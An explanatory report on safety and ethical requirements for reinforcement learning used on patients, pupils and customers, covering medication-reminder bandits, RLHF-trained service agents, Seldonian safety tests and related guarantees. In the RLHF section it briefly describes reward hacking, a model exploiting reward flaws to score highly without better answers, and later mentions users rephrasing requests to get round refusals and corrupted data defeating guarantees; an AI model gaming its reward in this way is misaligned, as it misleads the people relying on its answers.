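# Safety and ethical requirements for reinforcement learning in health care, education and customer service

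## How reinforcement learning reaches patients, pupils and customers

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns which actions to take by receiving rewards for them. Its best-known successes are in games and robotics, where a system can often practise for as long as its designers like in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. Researchers and companies now also apply RL to decisions about people, such as which reminder a patient gets, which exercise a pupil sees next, and how a company's chat agent answers a question about a bonus. It is also now a common step in making large language models, the text-generating programs that many people consult directly about an illness, an essay or a bill.

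Most patients, pupils and customers cannot tell whether a reinforcement learning system has made a good or bad decision, and there is no agreement on what developers must do about this. Some researchers want the learning algorithm to carry a statistical guarantee. Others want a trial on real people, or a structured argument that the system is safe for one particular use, and some would keep a qualified person between the system and the public.

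### An app that sends one message a day

The example below is an app that sends a woman with type 2 diabetes a daily message to help her keep taking her tablets. Most of its details come from *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), which tested a similar text-message service with 60 patients of a Boston hospital.

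Every day the app holds information about her, called the state: her age, how many medicines she takes, how long ago she last got a message that mentioned her family, and whether she has already taken today's tablets. The app then chooses an action, which here is a type of message. The Boston team wrote 128 texts that differed in tone (positive, negative or neutral), in whether they reported the patient's own record for the past week, and in three other respects. The reward is the fraction of the day's doses she took, as recorded by an electronic pill bottle. The policy gives the probability of sending each type of message in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the rewards.

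At the start nobody knows which messages work for this patient, so the app has to try some whose effect is uncertain, which is called exploration. Sending the message that has worked best so far is called exploitation. Every RL system that learns from live experience has to divide its decisions between the two. A simple method sends the best message so far on most days and a random one on the rest. Thompson sampling, a more refined method, sends each message with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

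Exploration has a price, which the theory calls regret. Over T days it is

E<sub>π*</sub>[R<sub>1</sub> + … + R<sub>T</sub>] − E<sub>L</sub>[R<sub>1</sub> + … + R<sub>T</sub>],

where the first term is the total reward to expect from the best policy π* and the second the total to expect from the learning system L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient takes 80% of her doses after the best message and 60% after another, and that the app sends the two equally often for 30 days. The regret is 15 × 0.2 = 3. If she is on one tablet a day, she has on average missed three tablets so that the app could learn. In a real deployment nobody can work this figure out, because it requires knowing the best policy, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out. The patient misses the tablets all the same.

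The reward deserves as much scrutiny as the exploration, because it is nearly always a proxy for the real goal. A pill-bottle record, for example, is a proxy for taking the tablet, which is itself meant to control blood sugar and, over the years, protect the eyes and kidneys. The proxy can be even further from the goal. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial that aimed to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Its algorithm looked for moments when a reminder would get participants to open the app within 30 minutes, but they could open the app many times a day without eating less salt.

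### When the learning takes place, and how far ahead it looks

The app above uses online learning, which means that it learns while in use, with each day's pill data feeding into the next day's choice. In offline learning, a developer instead trains a policy on stored records, such as hospital files that show each patient's state, the treatment doctors gave and the result. This avoids testing on new patients, but the files contain only the results of what doctors actually did, so developers can only estimate how a policy that acted differently would have performed. Many projects alternate between the two methods. Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a system learns in use, people analyse the data and revise the design, and the next version goes out, often to a different population.

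The Boston system was a contextual bandit, the one-step case of RL. A contextual bandit looks for the action a that gives the highest expected reward today, E[R | S = s, A = a], and ignores how that action affects tomorrow's state. Full RL also counts later rewards, usually as the sum R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the system in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) = 10 days ahead. A frightening message may get a patient to take today's tablet but also lead her to delete the app next month, and a bandit would count only the tablet. Gazi and colleagues consider the one-step assumption unlikely to hold where a system makes repeated decisions about the same person. Designers may still accept a short horizon because it makes learning more stable when data are scarce, as they usually are for any one patient.

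Language models also fit this scheme, though less obviously. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats the user's prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model itself as the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the model on good sample answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Other variants take the preferences from an AI system, or reward only answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. The known weakness is reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws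 in the reward to score highly without giving better answers. RLHF uses raters' preferences as a stand-in for the quality of an answer, but a rater judging an answer about chest pain is in a different position from the patient who has it.

### Three routes to the public

The oldest goal for reinforcement learning in medicine is a policy that advises professionals. For example, researchers trained the AI Clinician on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A doctor sees the recommendation and may ignore it. The system affects the patient only through the doctor's decisions, and the patient may never learn that it exists.

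On the second route, the policy acts on the person directly, with nobody in between, as in the Boston trial. Over six months, patients who received the messages took 74.3% of their doses and those who received none took 67.7%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). That is encouraging for a low-cost intervention, but the trial was small and the interval is wide. The trial also had no group that received ordinary, unpersonalised messages, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the learning. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, a larger trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, was better suited to that question because one group got daily messages selected by an RL algorithm, another got daily messages selected at random, and a third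 got only a weekly question about mood.

Reinforcement learning is used more routinely in education. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online tutoring system in which a policy chooses the help a student gets with a question. The deployed policy is a multi-armed bandit, which is even simpler than a contextual bandit because it ignores the state and looks for the help that works best on average for all students. It learned from logs of past sessions, with rewards for success on the student's second attempt and for performance over the whole practice session. In a live evaluation over more than 166,000 sessions, students did significantly better with it than with the policy that had generated the logs. In French schools, Adaptiv'Math uses a bandit called ZPDES to choose a pupil's next exercise, according to Lea.fr's *Individualisation et groupes adaptés*.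 Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) explain that ZPDES looks for the exercises on which the pupil is making the most progress. According to the research project GAIMHE, EvidenceB, the company behind Adaptiv'Math, reaches tens of thousands of classrooms, but this figure covers several products, some of which may not use ZPDES.

The third route is conversation with an RL-trained language model, as a health assistant, a tutor or a customer service agent. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe one that the company T-Tech now runs for customers with questions about its referral programme, which pays bonuses for inviting friends. The team took 4,270 past conversations, had the model write its own answers, and scored each answer mainly by

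p × (0.3 + 0.7c),

where p is the share of its factual claims that the evidence it had looked up supports, and c is roughly how much it covers of what a human operator had told the customer, counting only what the team could verify. An answer that is wholly supported but covers none of the operator's points scores 0.3. One that covers all of them while half of its own claims lack support scores 0.5.

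In an eight-day randomised test, the agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, against 63.3% for the scripted bot it was to replace. The team acknowledges that a closed conversation may not mean a solved problem, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The reward mostly favoured avoiding unsupported or rule-breaking content. On 500 stored conversations, training cut the share of text answers with such content from 68.6% to 8.6%, but the share of responses that addressed what the customer needed also fell, from 89.0% to 71.5%.

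Some agents learn from their work without RL. Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta runs an agent in seven regions that can take actions such as issuing refunds. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this agent learns by self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has been told what went wrong in a failed conversation teaches a copy that has not. The method uses no reward. For some of the largest deployments, outsiders cannot tell whether RL was used. The software company Intercom claims in *Announcing Fin Apex* that its agent Fin resolves almost two million customer issues a week, but does not state there whether RL helped train Fin's model.

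### Two kinds of non-expert

"Non-expert" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different remedies. It can mean the person the system serves (the patient, pupil or customer), who relies on the output without the knowledge to check it. It can also mean the operator, who applies a learning algorithm without training in statistics or machine learning. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) is mainly about the operator, who may well be a first-rate doctor or scientist. It argues that the algorithm's designer, not its user, should be responsible for keeping it from doing harm.

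Their diabetes example shows why an operator's good intentions are not enough. In a simulation of insulin dosing, they gave a standard algorithm a reward that penalised low blood sugar, as a sensible doctor would. The algorithm still often proposed dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common. Such operators are probably becoming more common, since RL is now available as a service. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, warns that the training signal becomes too noisy if a model can earn reward by lucky guesses, but it is the customer who has to notice whether a given task has that defect.

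A tool that protects the operator may do little for the person being served. For example, a hospital can set a limit on harm correctly while the patient still does not know that an algorithm chose her dose.

### What the people served are owed

Reinforcement learning systems with non-expert users must meet six requirements: reliability, limits on harm, consent, honest disclosure, fair treatment of groups, and a way to complain or reach a person.

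Reliability comes first because people who cannot spot a bad decision depend on the system making few of them. Professional reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the T-Tech agent's conversations that they examined, compared with 25.9% for the old bot, and critical errors were rare, at 0.7%. But a customer who reads a wrong deadline for a bonus has nothing to check it against, and experiments are needed to show how well people do with such help. Even specialists can struggle to explain these systems. In the Boston trial, patients took 81.1% of their doses on days with a negative message and 76.1% on days with a positive one, yet the algorithm moved away from negative messages over the months. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that patients differed in their responses and that the order of messages mattered, but a patient cannot judge either explanation from the messages on her phone.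 Often no one else is available to check the system's decisions. Clément and colleagues give large classes as the reason for automated tutoring, so the teacher who might catch a bad sequence of exercises has little time to look. Good average results are also not enough, since Gazi and colleagues note that an online learner can perform very poorly in its early stages, so the first patients may get worse decisions than later ones.

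Limits on harm are a separate requirement because some errors cannot be undone, and a high average reward can include a few disasters. A missed tablet is usually recoverable, but an overdose of insulin may not be. A designer can set some limits by restricting the actions available to the agent. T-Tech's agent can look up records but cannot change them, and requests that need more authority go to a human operator. Keeta's agent can move money, so an error there has consequences before anyone reviews it.

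When a system explores by trying uncertain actions on people, they become subjects in an experiment, which raises the question of consent. The Boston patients signed consent forms, and their endocrinologists also had to agree. In the university course of *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024), the software assigned teaching policies to students at random, but RL policies were eligible only if they had passed a check by experts, and students could quit the study or decline to have their activity logged. Companies are more relaxed about consent in customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) argues for testing customer service agents on simulated customers first, partly because a live comparison exposes real customers to whatever change is being tested. Stoianov and colleagues cover privacy and human oversight in their ethics section, but do not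 discuss whether the customers in their test had agreed to it. Asking permission for every change to a chat agent would be absurd, and the stakes of the decision seem a better guide than the sector to when consent is needed.

Honest disclosure matters because people can discount advice only if they know where it comes from and what it is for. The customers of T-Tech, Keeta and Fin all see a chat window, and knowing what the reward was would help them more than knowing that RL was involved. For example, a reminder meant to get people to open an app deserves different weight from one meant to get them to eat less salt. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes "Reward Reports", documents that set out what a system optimises and the risks of that choice, and that developers keep up to date after deployment. Such a report would be more useful to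 a regulator or a hospital than to a patient, who needs a sentence or two.

Fair treatment of groups is a requirement because designers pool data across users when they have little for each person. Gazi and colleagues warn that this biases the policy toward the population average. A pupil who needs a different kind of hint from most of her classmates then gets the kind that suits the majority. The Boston algorithm took race, sex and education into account, which might reduce this bias or might build in differences in service between groups. In an exploratory analysis, patients under 65 and white patients responded better than others to most kinds of message. Only 29 patients received the messages, so this could easily be chance, but an overall average would hide such a gap.

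The last requirement, a way to complain or reach a person, exists because the others will sometimes fail. The person affected may be the only one who knows that something has gone wrong, even if she cannot say what. Companies do provide ways to reach a person. Fin, for example, uses a separate model to decide when to pass a conversation to a human. But commercial targets can discourage these transfers. T-Tech's stated aim in deployment was to raise the share of conversations closed without an operator while keeping critical errors below a set limit, so every customer who reached a person counted as a failure to automate.

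## The view that the learning algorithm must carry a statistical guarantee

A learning algorithm can protect people who cannot check a system's decisions by returning a new policy only if the data show, with high confidence, that the policy keeps harm within a limit. The main statement of this view is *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, including Emma Brunskill and Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published it in *Science* in 2019, after a 2017 preprint. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

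### Why the duty falls on the designer

In ordinary machine learning, the operator controls a system mainly by choosing what it maximises and which solutions it may consider. Both choices require knowledge that doctors and teachers rarely have. A doctor would need to know which settings of a neural network harm patients in order to exclude dangerous policies in advance. If she used a penalty to discourage them instead, she would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the rest of the reward. Even a sensible penalty can fail, as it did in the insulin simulation, because an algorithm with limited data may return a policy that performs worse than estimated.

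Finding the cause afterwards is no easier. In their preprint, Thomas and colleagues simulate 1,000 past job applicants, half from each of two groups, and use ordinary regression, not RL, to fit a straight line that predicts aptitude from a résumé score. Aptitude averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other. Over 10,000 such datasets, the predictions are on average too low for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one, and the two average errors differ by 0.67. The gap comes from the goal of minimising squared error, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. An operator would probably suspect instead too few applicants from one group, biased records, too little data or the wrong shape of curve. But the groups are equal in size, the records are accurate, unlimited data would leave the gap as it is, and the best possible predictor is a straight line.

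The team concludes that designers should ask what the algorithm could have let the operator do, rather than what she did wrong. Because designers may not know what counts as harm in a clinic they have never seen, Seldonian algorithms let the operator define the harm and choose how much risk to accept, while the algorithm handles the statistics. The operator may not need a formula to define the harm. In the insulin example in UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a medical researcher looks at blood-sugar traces from past days and marks those that fell too low. She has to recognise the harm but does not have to know which dosing rules cause it.

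### What the guarantee promises

A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data the operator supplies, such as the records of past patients. The algorithm is a, and a(D) is the policy it learns from those data. The function g measures undesirable behaviour on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. For example, if the operator will tolerate harm in 5% of cases, g is the policy's true harm rate minus 0.05. Pr stands for probability, and δ is the highest probability the operator will accept that the policy exceeds the limit.

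The probability is taken over the datasets the algorithm could have received. A hospital that had happened to treat other patients would hold different records, and some sets of records would make a harmful policy look safe. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a policy that exceeds the limit on harm for at most 5% of these datasets. The operator has also set the limit on harm at 5%, but that figure is the share of patients a policy may harm.

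In the insulin work the team set a relative limit:

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ<sub>0</sub>] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where θ is the new policy, θ<sub>0</sub> is the existing one, H is the record of one day's treatment, and r′ is a score that the operator defines. If she gives −1 to a day with dangerously low blood sugar and 0 to any other day, g is the new policy's rate of bad days minus the old policy's rate. The algorithm then guarantees, with high probability, that it will not make bad days more frequent. That is a modest promise if the old treatment was poor.

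Researchers at UMass Amherst argue that an algorithm required to be certain of avoiding harm could never act, because no finite set of records can provide that certainty. This applies even to insulin treatment, where some readers may want certainty.

### The held-out safety test

The algorithm in UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* splits the data into two parts. It searches the first part for a candidate, the policy with the best predicted results among those it predicts will pass the safety test. It then uses the second part, which played no role in the search, to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep using whatever she used before.

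The split is necessary because a search through many policies tends to pick ones that look safe by chance. Suppose that each of 20 harmful policies has a 5% chance of looking safe on a given set of records. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Testing a single candidate on fresh records brings the risk back to 5%. The risk rises again, for the same reason, if an operator reacts to No Solution Found by changing the settings and repeating the test on the same held-out records until something passes.

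During the search, the algorithm doubles the margin of error when it predicts whether a policy will pass, because its predictions would otherwise be too optimistic. UMass Amherst calls this a hack. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data for the search and 60% for the test, a split the tutorial describes as arbitrary. These choices affect how often the operator gets a new policy, but the guarantee holds regardless.

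For a worked example, suppose a clinic will accept a policy that harms at most 5% of patients, with δ = 0.05. It has 300 held-out cases that show directly how the candidate performs, and 6 of those patients came to harm, which is 2%. (Usually the cases come from an older policy, so the algorithm has to reweight them to estimate how the new one would do.) The upper bound based on Student's t-distribution is

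m + t × s/√n,

where m is the share of patients harmed, n is the number of cases, s is the standard deviation of the results (counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0), and t is a multiplier from statistical tables, about 1.65 here. The bound is 0.02 + 1.65 × 0.140/√300 = 0.033, or 3.3%. That is below 5%, so the algorithm returns the policy.

Now suppose the clinic has only 50 held-out cases, with 1 harm. The rate is again 2%, but the bound is 0.02 + 1.68 × 0.141/√50 = 0.054, or 5.4%, and the algorithm returns No Solution Found. The policy may be just as safe as before, but the clinic has too little evidence to show it.

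The t bound assumes that the average over the test cases follows a normal distribution. That is reasonable for large samples of ordinary measurements but doubtful for rare events. If none of 20 patients is harmed, s is zero and the upper bound is 0%, even though 20 patients are too few to rule out harm. A policy that harms 10% of patients has a 12% chance of harming none of the 20, so it would pass more than twice as often as δ allows. The rule of three, a rule of thumb for samples with no harm, gives an upper bound of about 3/n, or 15% here. The Seldonian Toolkit, software for building these algorithms, labels those that use the t bound "quasi-Seldonian" because they rely on the normality assumption.

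Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption. Its bound, m + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), is valid for any number of independent results between 0 and 1. For the 300 cases it gives 9.1%, so the policy fails. The bound is stricter because it ignores how much the results varied. It has to hold even when results vary as widely as possible, with half the patients harmed, whereas 294 of these 300 patients had the same result. At a harm rate of 2%, the clinic would need almost 1,700 cases for the policy to pass.

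| Held-out cases | Harms | Student's t bound | Exact binomial bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 5.4% | 9.1% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% | 27.4% |

The exact bound treats each case as the toss of a weighted coin. When harm is a yes or no outcome that the clinic observes directly, there is little reason to use another bound. But once an algorithm has reweighted old records, the results are no longer zeros and ones, so the designer has to choose between an approximate bound and a very cautious one.

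### Insulin, grades and online tutorials

In the insulin simulation, the policy sets the parameters of a bolus calculator, the formula that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The team compared their Seldonian algorithm with the standard one, which worked similarly but had no safety limit. Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, whereas the standard one often did. The preprint cites research suggesting that such an increase could triple a patient's risk of dying within five years.

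The guarantee delayed improvements in treatment. A safe improvement required 3 to 6 months of data according to the preprint, and 1 to 5 months according to the *Science* paper, which reports a later version of the experiment. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* explains that the algorithm tunes the calculator for a single patient, so she would stay on her existing settings during that time. Waiting that long for the guarantee seems reasonable when the illness is lifelong.

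A simulator is an easier test of a guarantee than real patients are, because the simulated patient's body works the same way from month to month and the test data therefore resemble the future. A real patient may catch flu, take up running or change her diet. Thomas and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of principle and do not recommend deploying the policies they found. When the paper appeared, Stanford News reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

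The grade study used real records but did not involve RL. The team used the entrance-exam scores of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their average grades over the first three semesters of university. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The operator's limit was a gap of 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Both versions of the Seldonian algorithm stayed within this limit and never returned No Solution Found, which suggests that a designer with plenty of data can have the guarantee without much sacrifice.

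A second experiment with the same students tested whether operators could supply their own definition of fairness. The task was to predict whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions. The Seldonian algorithm satisfied all five, while two other methods designed for fairness each violated at least one. The result supports letting operators define harm, since a tool with one built-in definition protects only people who share that definition.

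The bandit for online tutorials is the closest example to the settings where pupils encounter RL. Thomas describes a user study in which Sarah Brockman, then a student in the group, deployed this contextual bandit to improve tutorials without helping most students at the expense of a protected minority. A bandit that maximizes only the average outcome would harm the minority if the majority gained enough to outweigh the loss. The fairness constraint prevents this with high probability, provided that the operator has specified the protected group and the data record who belongs to it.

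### A guarantee for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test after RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on the earlier Safe RLHF, which collects separate judgements about which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learns to predict the harmfulness judgements. HC-RLHF trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a deliberately inflated margin of error, below a limit. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, and HC-RLHF calculates a t bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, HC-RLHF returns No Solution Found, and the developer can go back to the original model.

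The team tested this on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. Where HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both produced a safe answer, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF answer higher in 70% of cases for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen2.5. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 new prompts, the LLaMA model trained with HC-RLHF gave the more helpful answer in 55% of comparisons and the less helpful one in 30%. Its answer was judged more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. These results are evidence against the common worry that a safety limit must make a model less useful, although all the judges were models.

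The evidence for the guarantee itself is weaker. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials without a failure are only just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%, and these trials used resampled versions of the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one. In a comparison at five cost limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and HC-RLHF met all five, but the team ran each only once and warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single trial.

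A deeper problem is that the guarantee depends on how the cost model scores harm. The theorem concerns the average score, so it doesn't protect against a dangerous answer about chest pain that the model scores as harmless. The zero on the model's scale is also uncertain, because the model learns only from comparisons between answers, and adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF had extra training terms that pushed harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. An average cost below zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm to people. A guarantee about the average also allows individual unsafe answers, and the cost model still scored between 1% and 3% of the HC-RLHF models' answers as unsafe.

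A hospital could fix part of this problem by having clinicians score the answers in the held-out test. The statistics would work the same way, and the bound would then apply to harm as clinicians judge it. Scoring would take a lot of their time, since the team's larger experiment set aside 4,000 prompts for the safety test.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Seldonian algorithms protect only against harms that somebody has named. A limit on low blood sugar gives no guarantee about high blood sugar, and a limit on unfairness between men and women gives none about unfairness between older and younger pupils. Thomas and colleagues concede this at the start of their paper, but reply that it would be valuable just to prevent the harms that operators could have named but had no effective way to avoid. This reply is convincing for insulin, where doctors have long known the main danger, but weaker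 for a chat agent that customers can ask about anything. In either case, the operator names the harms and chooses δ, and the method does not require her to ask the patients or customers.

The guarantee also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. If a clinic tests a policy on adults and then uses it for teenagers, the bound no longer applies. Chittepu and colleagues make the same point about language models, because users may rephrase a harmful request to get round a refusal or start asking about different things. Thomas also acknowledges that Pinar Ozisik, a doctoral student in the group, found that corrupted data, whether accidental or malicious, can make the guarantees of Seldonian RL algorithms fail badly. He lists research projects on changing populations, environments that drift over time and resistance to attack, but a hospital that buys such a system today still has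 to check that its patients resemble those in the test.

A third complaint is that the method often returns no policy. *SNPL* (2025), which proposes an alternative to splitting the data, observes that when effects are small and candidates many, a policy that seems to meet the guarantee on the learning data often fails on the test data. This does not directly harm patients, because the safety test keeps the failed policy out of use. But the operator has used up her data without getting a new policy, and is strongly tempted to try again on the same records. The usual alternative to splitting is to test every candidate on all the data and correct for the number of tests, but according to *SNPL* this makes the guarantees too conservative to be much use when there are many candidates. UMass Amherst describes its algorithms as surprisingly simple and invites other researchers to design ones that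 need less data.

No Solution Found also makes δ harder to interpret. The formula limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy, counting runs that return nothing as safe. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the algorithm on their own data with δ = 0.05, and 900 get No Solution Found. On average, at most 50 hospitals will receive an unsafe policy. But only 100 receive any policy, so as many as half of the policies in use could be unsafe. The promised 95% can therefore mislead a patient, who cares about the policy her own hospital is using. Regulators who rely on such guarantees should ask how often the algorithm returned nothing.

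The held-out test is still a reasonable requirement. When people can count the harm and the setting changes slowly, the test takes little effort compared with the damage it can prevent, and a developer who cannot pass it has little basis for claiming that a policy is safe. It therefore suits the insulin calculator much better than the chat agent.

### Easing away from a trusted policy

A pass-or-fail test wastes some information, because a policy that is too risky as a whole may still contain useful changes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, propose a way to adopt a new policy only as far as the evidence allows. They start with a policy π<sub>0</sub> whose risk is known to be acceptable and an improved but untested policy π. The system then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

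min(π(a | x), β × π<sub>0</sub>(a | x)),

where x is the situation, a is the action, and β controls how far the system may depart from the old policy.

In an invented example, the old policy raises a patient's dose at 10% of visits and otherwise leaves it alone, while the new policy would raise it at 60%. With β = 2, the weight for raising the dose is 0.2, the smaller of 0.6 and 2 × 0.1, and the weight for leaving it alone is 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 2 × 0.9. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives a one-in-three chance of raising the dose. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large β gives the new one.

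The method starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each step it estimates the risk by reweighting the old policy's results and adds an allowance in case the next patient has the worst possible outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds the operator's limit α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term that is small if replacing one record would barely change the chosen β.

This guarantee is weaker than the Seldonian one because it holds only on average over the records that the system might have received, so it has no δ. An unlucky set of records could lead to a policy well above the limit, as long as luckier sets would balance it out. In return, the operator can work with less evidence. The paper's medical experiment shows this trade-off, although it filtered statements out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to health questions rather than controlling an RL policy. The share of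 false statements among those the filter retained stayed at or below each target. The filter also retained at least as many true statements as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

Caution may even improve results. In a synthetic task modelled on the design of biological molecules, a small language model learned from pairs of better and worse designs, without a separate reward model. When its risk was not limited, it came to produce invalid designs more than 80% of the time. Moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. Mistakes matter more with patients than in a simulation, and a system also stops learning from patients who abandon it after a few bad decisions.

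Prinster and colleagues accept that their guarantee suits decisions about a whole population better than decisions about one person, and that it may need recalibrating when the population changes.

### Harm to individuals

In the worked example, the clinic's policy could pass with a harm rate of 2% even if every harmed patient had kidney disease. An operator who suspects this can set a separate limit for each group, but each limit needs its own test cases, and these run out quickly, as in the example of the clinic with 50 cases. The insulin algorithm avoids part of this problem because all its data come from one patient, so the average is over her own days. Few other applications have months of data on each person before they have to act.

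Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm for the individual. A patient suffers harm if the chosen treatment leaves her worse off than a reference treatment would have. For patients in state x, the harm rate is

Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x),

where Y(a) is the outcome under the chosen treatment a and Y(a′) is the outcome that the same patient would have had under the reference a′. The paper illustrates this with four imaginary patients who may have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half of the cases. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter. Most people would probably choose the second plan, and an algorithm that maximises the average never will.

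The learning method estimates the harm rate for each treatment, subtracts a penalty proportional to it from the recorded outcome, and then runs an ordinary RL algorithm on the adjusted data. The difficulty lies in the estimate, because no patient has both treatments at the same moment. Li and colleagues fill the gap by assuming a particular statistical link, called a copula, between the two outcomes, with a correlation ρ that the analyst has to choose. If both outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

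Φ((r′ − r)/σ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′,

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the chosen and the reference treatment, s and s′ are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the chosen treatment is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. If ρ is 0, it harms 36% of patients. If ρ is 0.9, it harms 13%. Records of who received what and how they fared are equally consistent with both figures.

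On data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, a policy that ignored individual harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%. With a penalty of 5 and ρ = 0, the outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8%. The treatment choices recorded in the data had a worse outcome (3.35) and a higher harm rate (38%) than either policy. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values for ρ, and they do this themselves. However, they report the same harm rate at every ρ for the policy that ignored harm, although their formula makes that rate depend on ρ, so their results don't reliably show how much the assumption about ρ matters.

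Larger datasets of the same kind will not determine the value of ρ. An operator who wants a limit on individual harm therefore has to base it partly on medical judgement about how patients differ, which doctors have and algorithm designers usually lack.

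## The view that a policy must be tried on people before it is trusted

A safety test on old records covers only part of what happens when people use a policy. The policy may recommend a sound dose to a doctor who has stopped reading its alerts, or send a well-chosen message to a phone that is off. Many health researchers therefore treat a policy as an intervention, like a drug or a course of therapy, and want to measure its effects on people before anyone relies on it.

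Zhao (2026) sets out the case for this view in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field. Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore a policy's recommendations, so a patient's treatment depends on both the policy and the doctor. If the policy moves patients away from the usual treatment, it will soon be making decisions about patients in conditions that few of the old records cover, and it may do worse there than it did at the start. Results also depend on the hospital, because another one may have fewer nurses or record its treatments differently.

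The held-out test is still useful because it can keep a bad policy out of a trial, but the harms it checks for rarely include annoyance with alerts.

### Six rungs of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder. The examples below apply it to an app that sends reminders to take tablets.

| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem match the real one? | Doctors and patients agree that doses taken are a sensible reward |
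| Identification | Can the old records support a comparison? | Similar patients appear in the records with and without a reminder |
| Estimation | Does the policy look better than current practice? | Several ways of estimating its results from the records agree |
| Stress testing | Do the results survive plausible changes? | The policy still looks good for older patients, or if many people ignore it |
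| Prospective study | Does the policy help people in ordinary use? | Patients in a trial take more of their tablets |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Staff track results by group and can withdraw the policy |

A project can fail at any step, and success at a higher step does not make up for a gap at a lower one. Identification is especially hard in intensive care, where the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the records only partly capture. A policy trained on such records may recommend a rare treatment in the situations where there is least evidence about it. Collecting more records may not help. Zhao notes that even millions of records can include almost no cases of a rare action in a rare situation.

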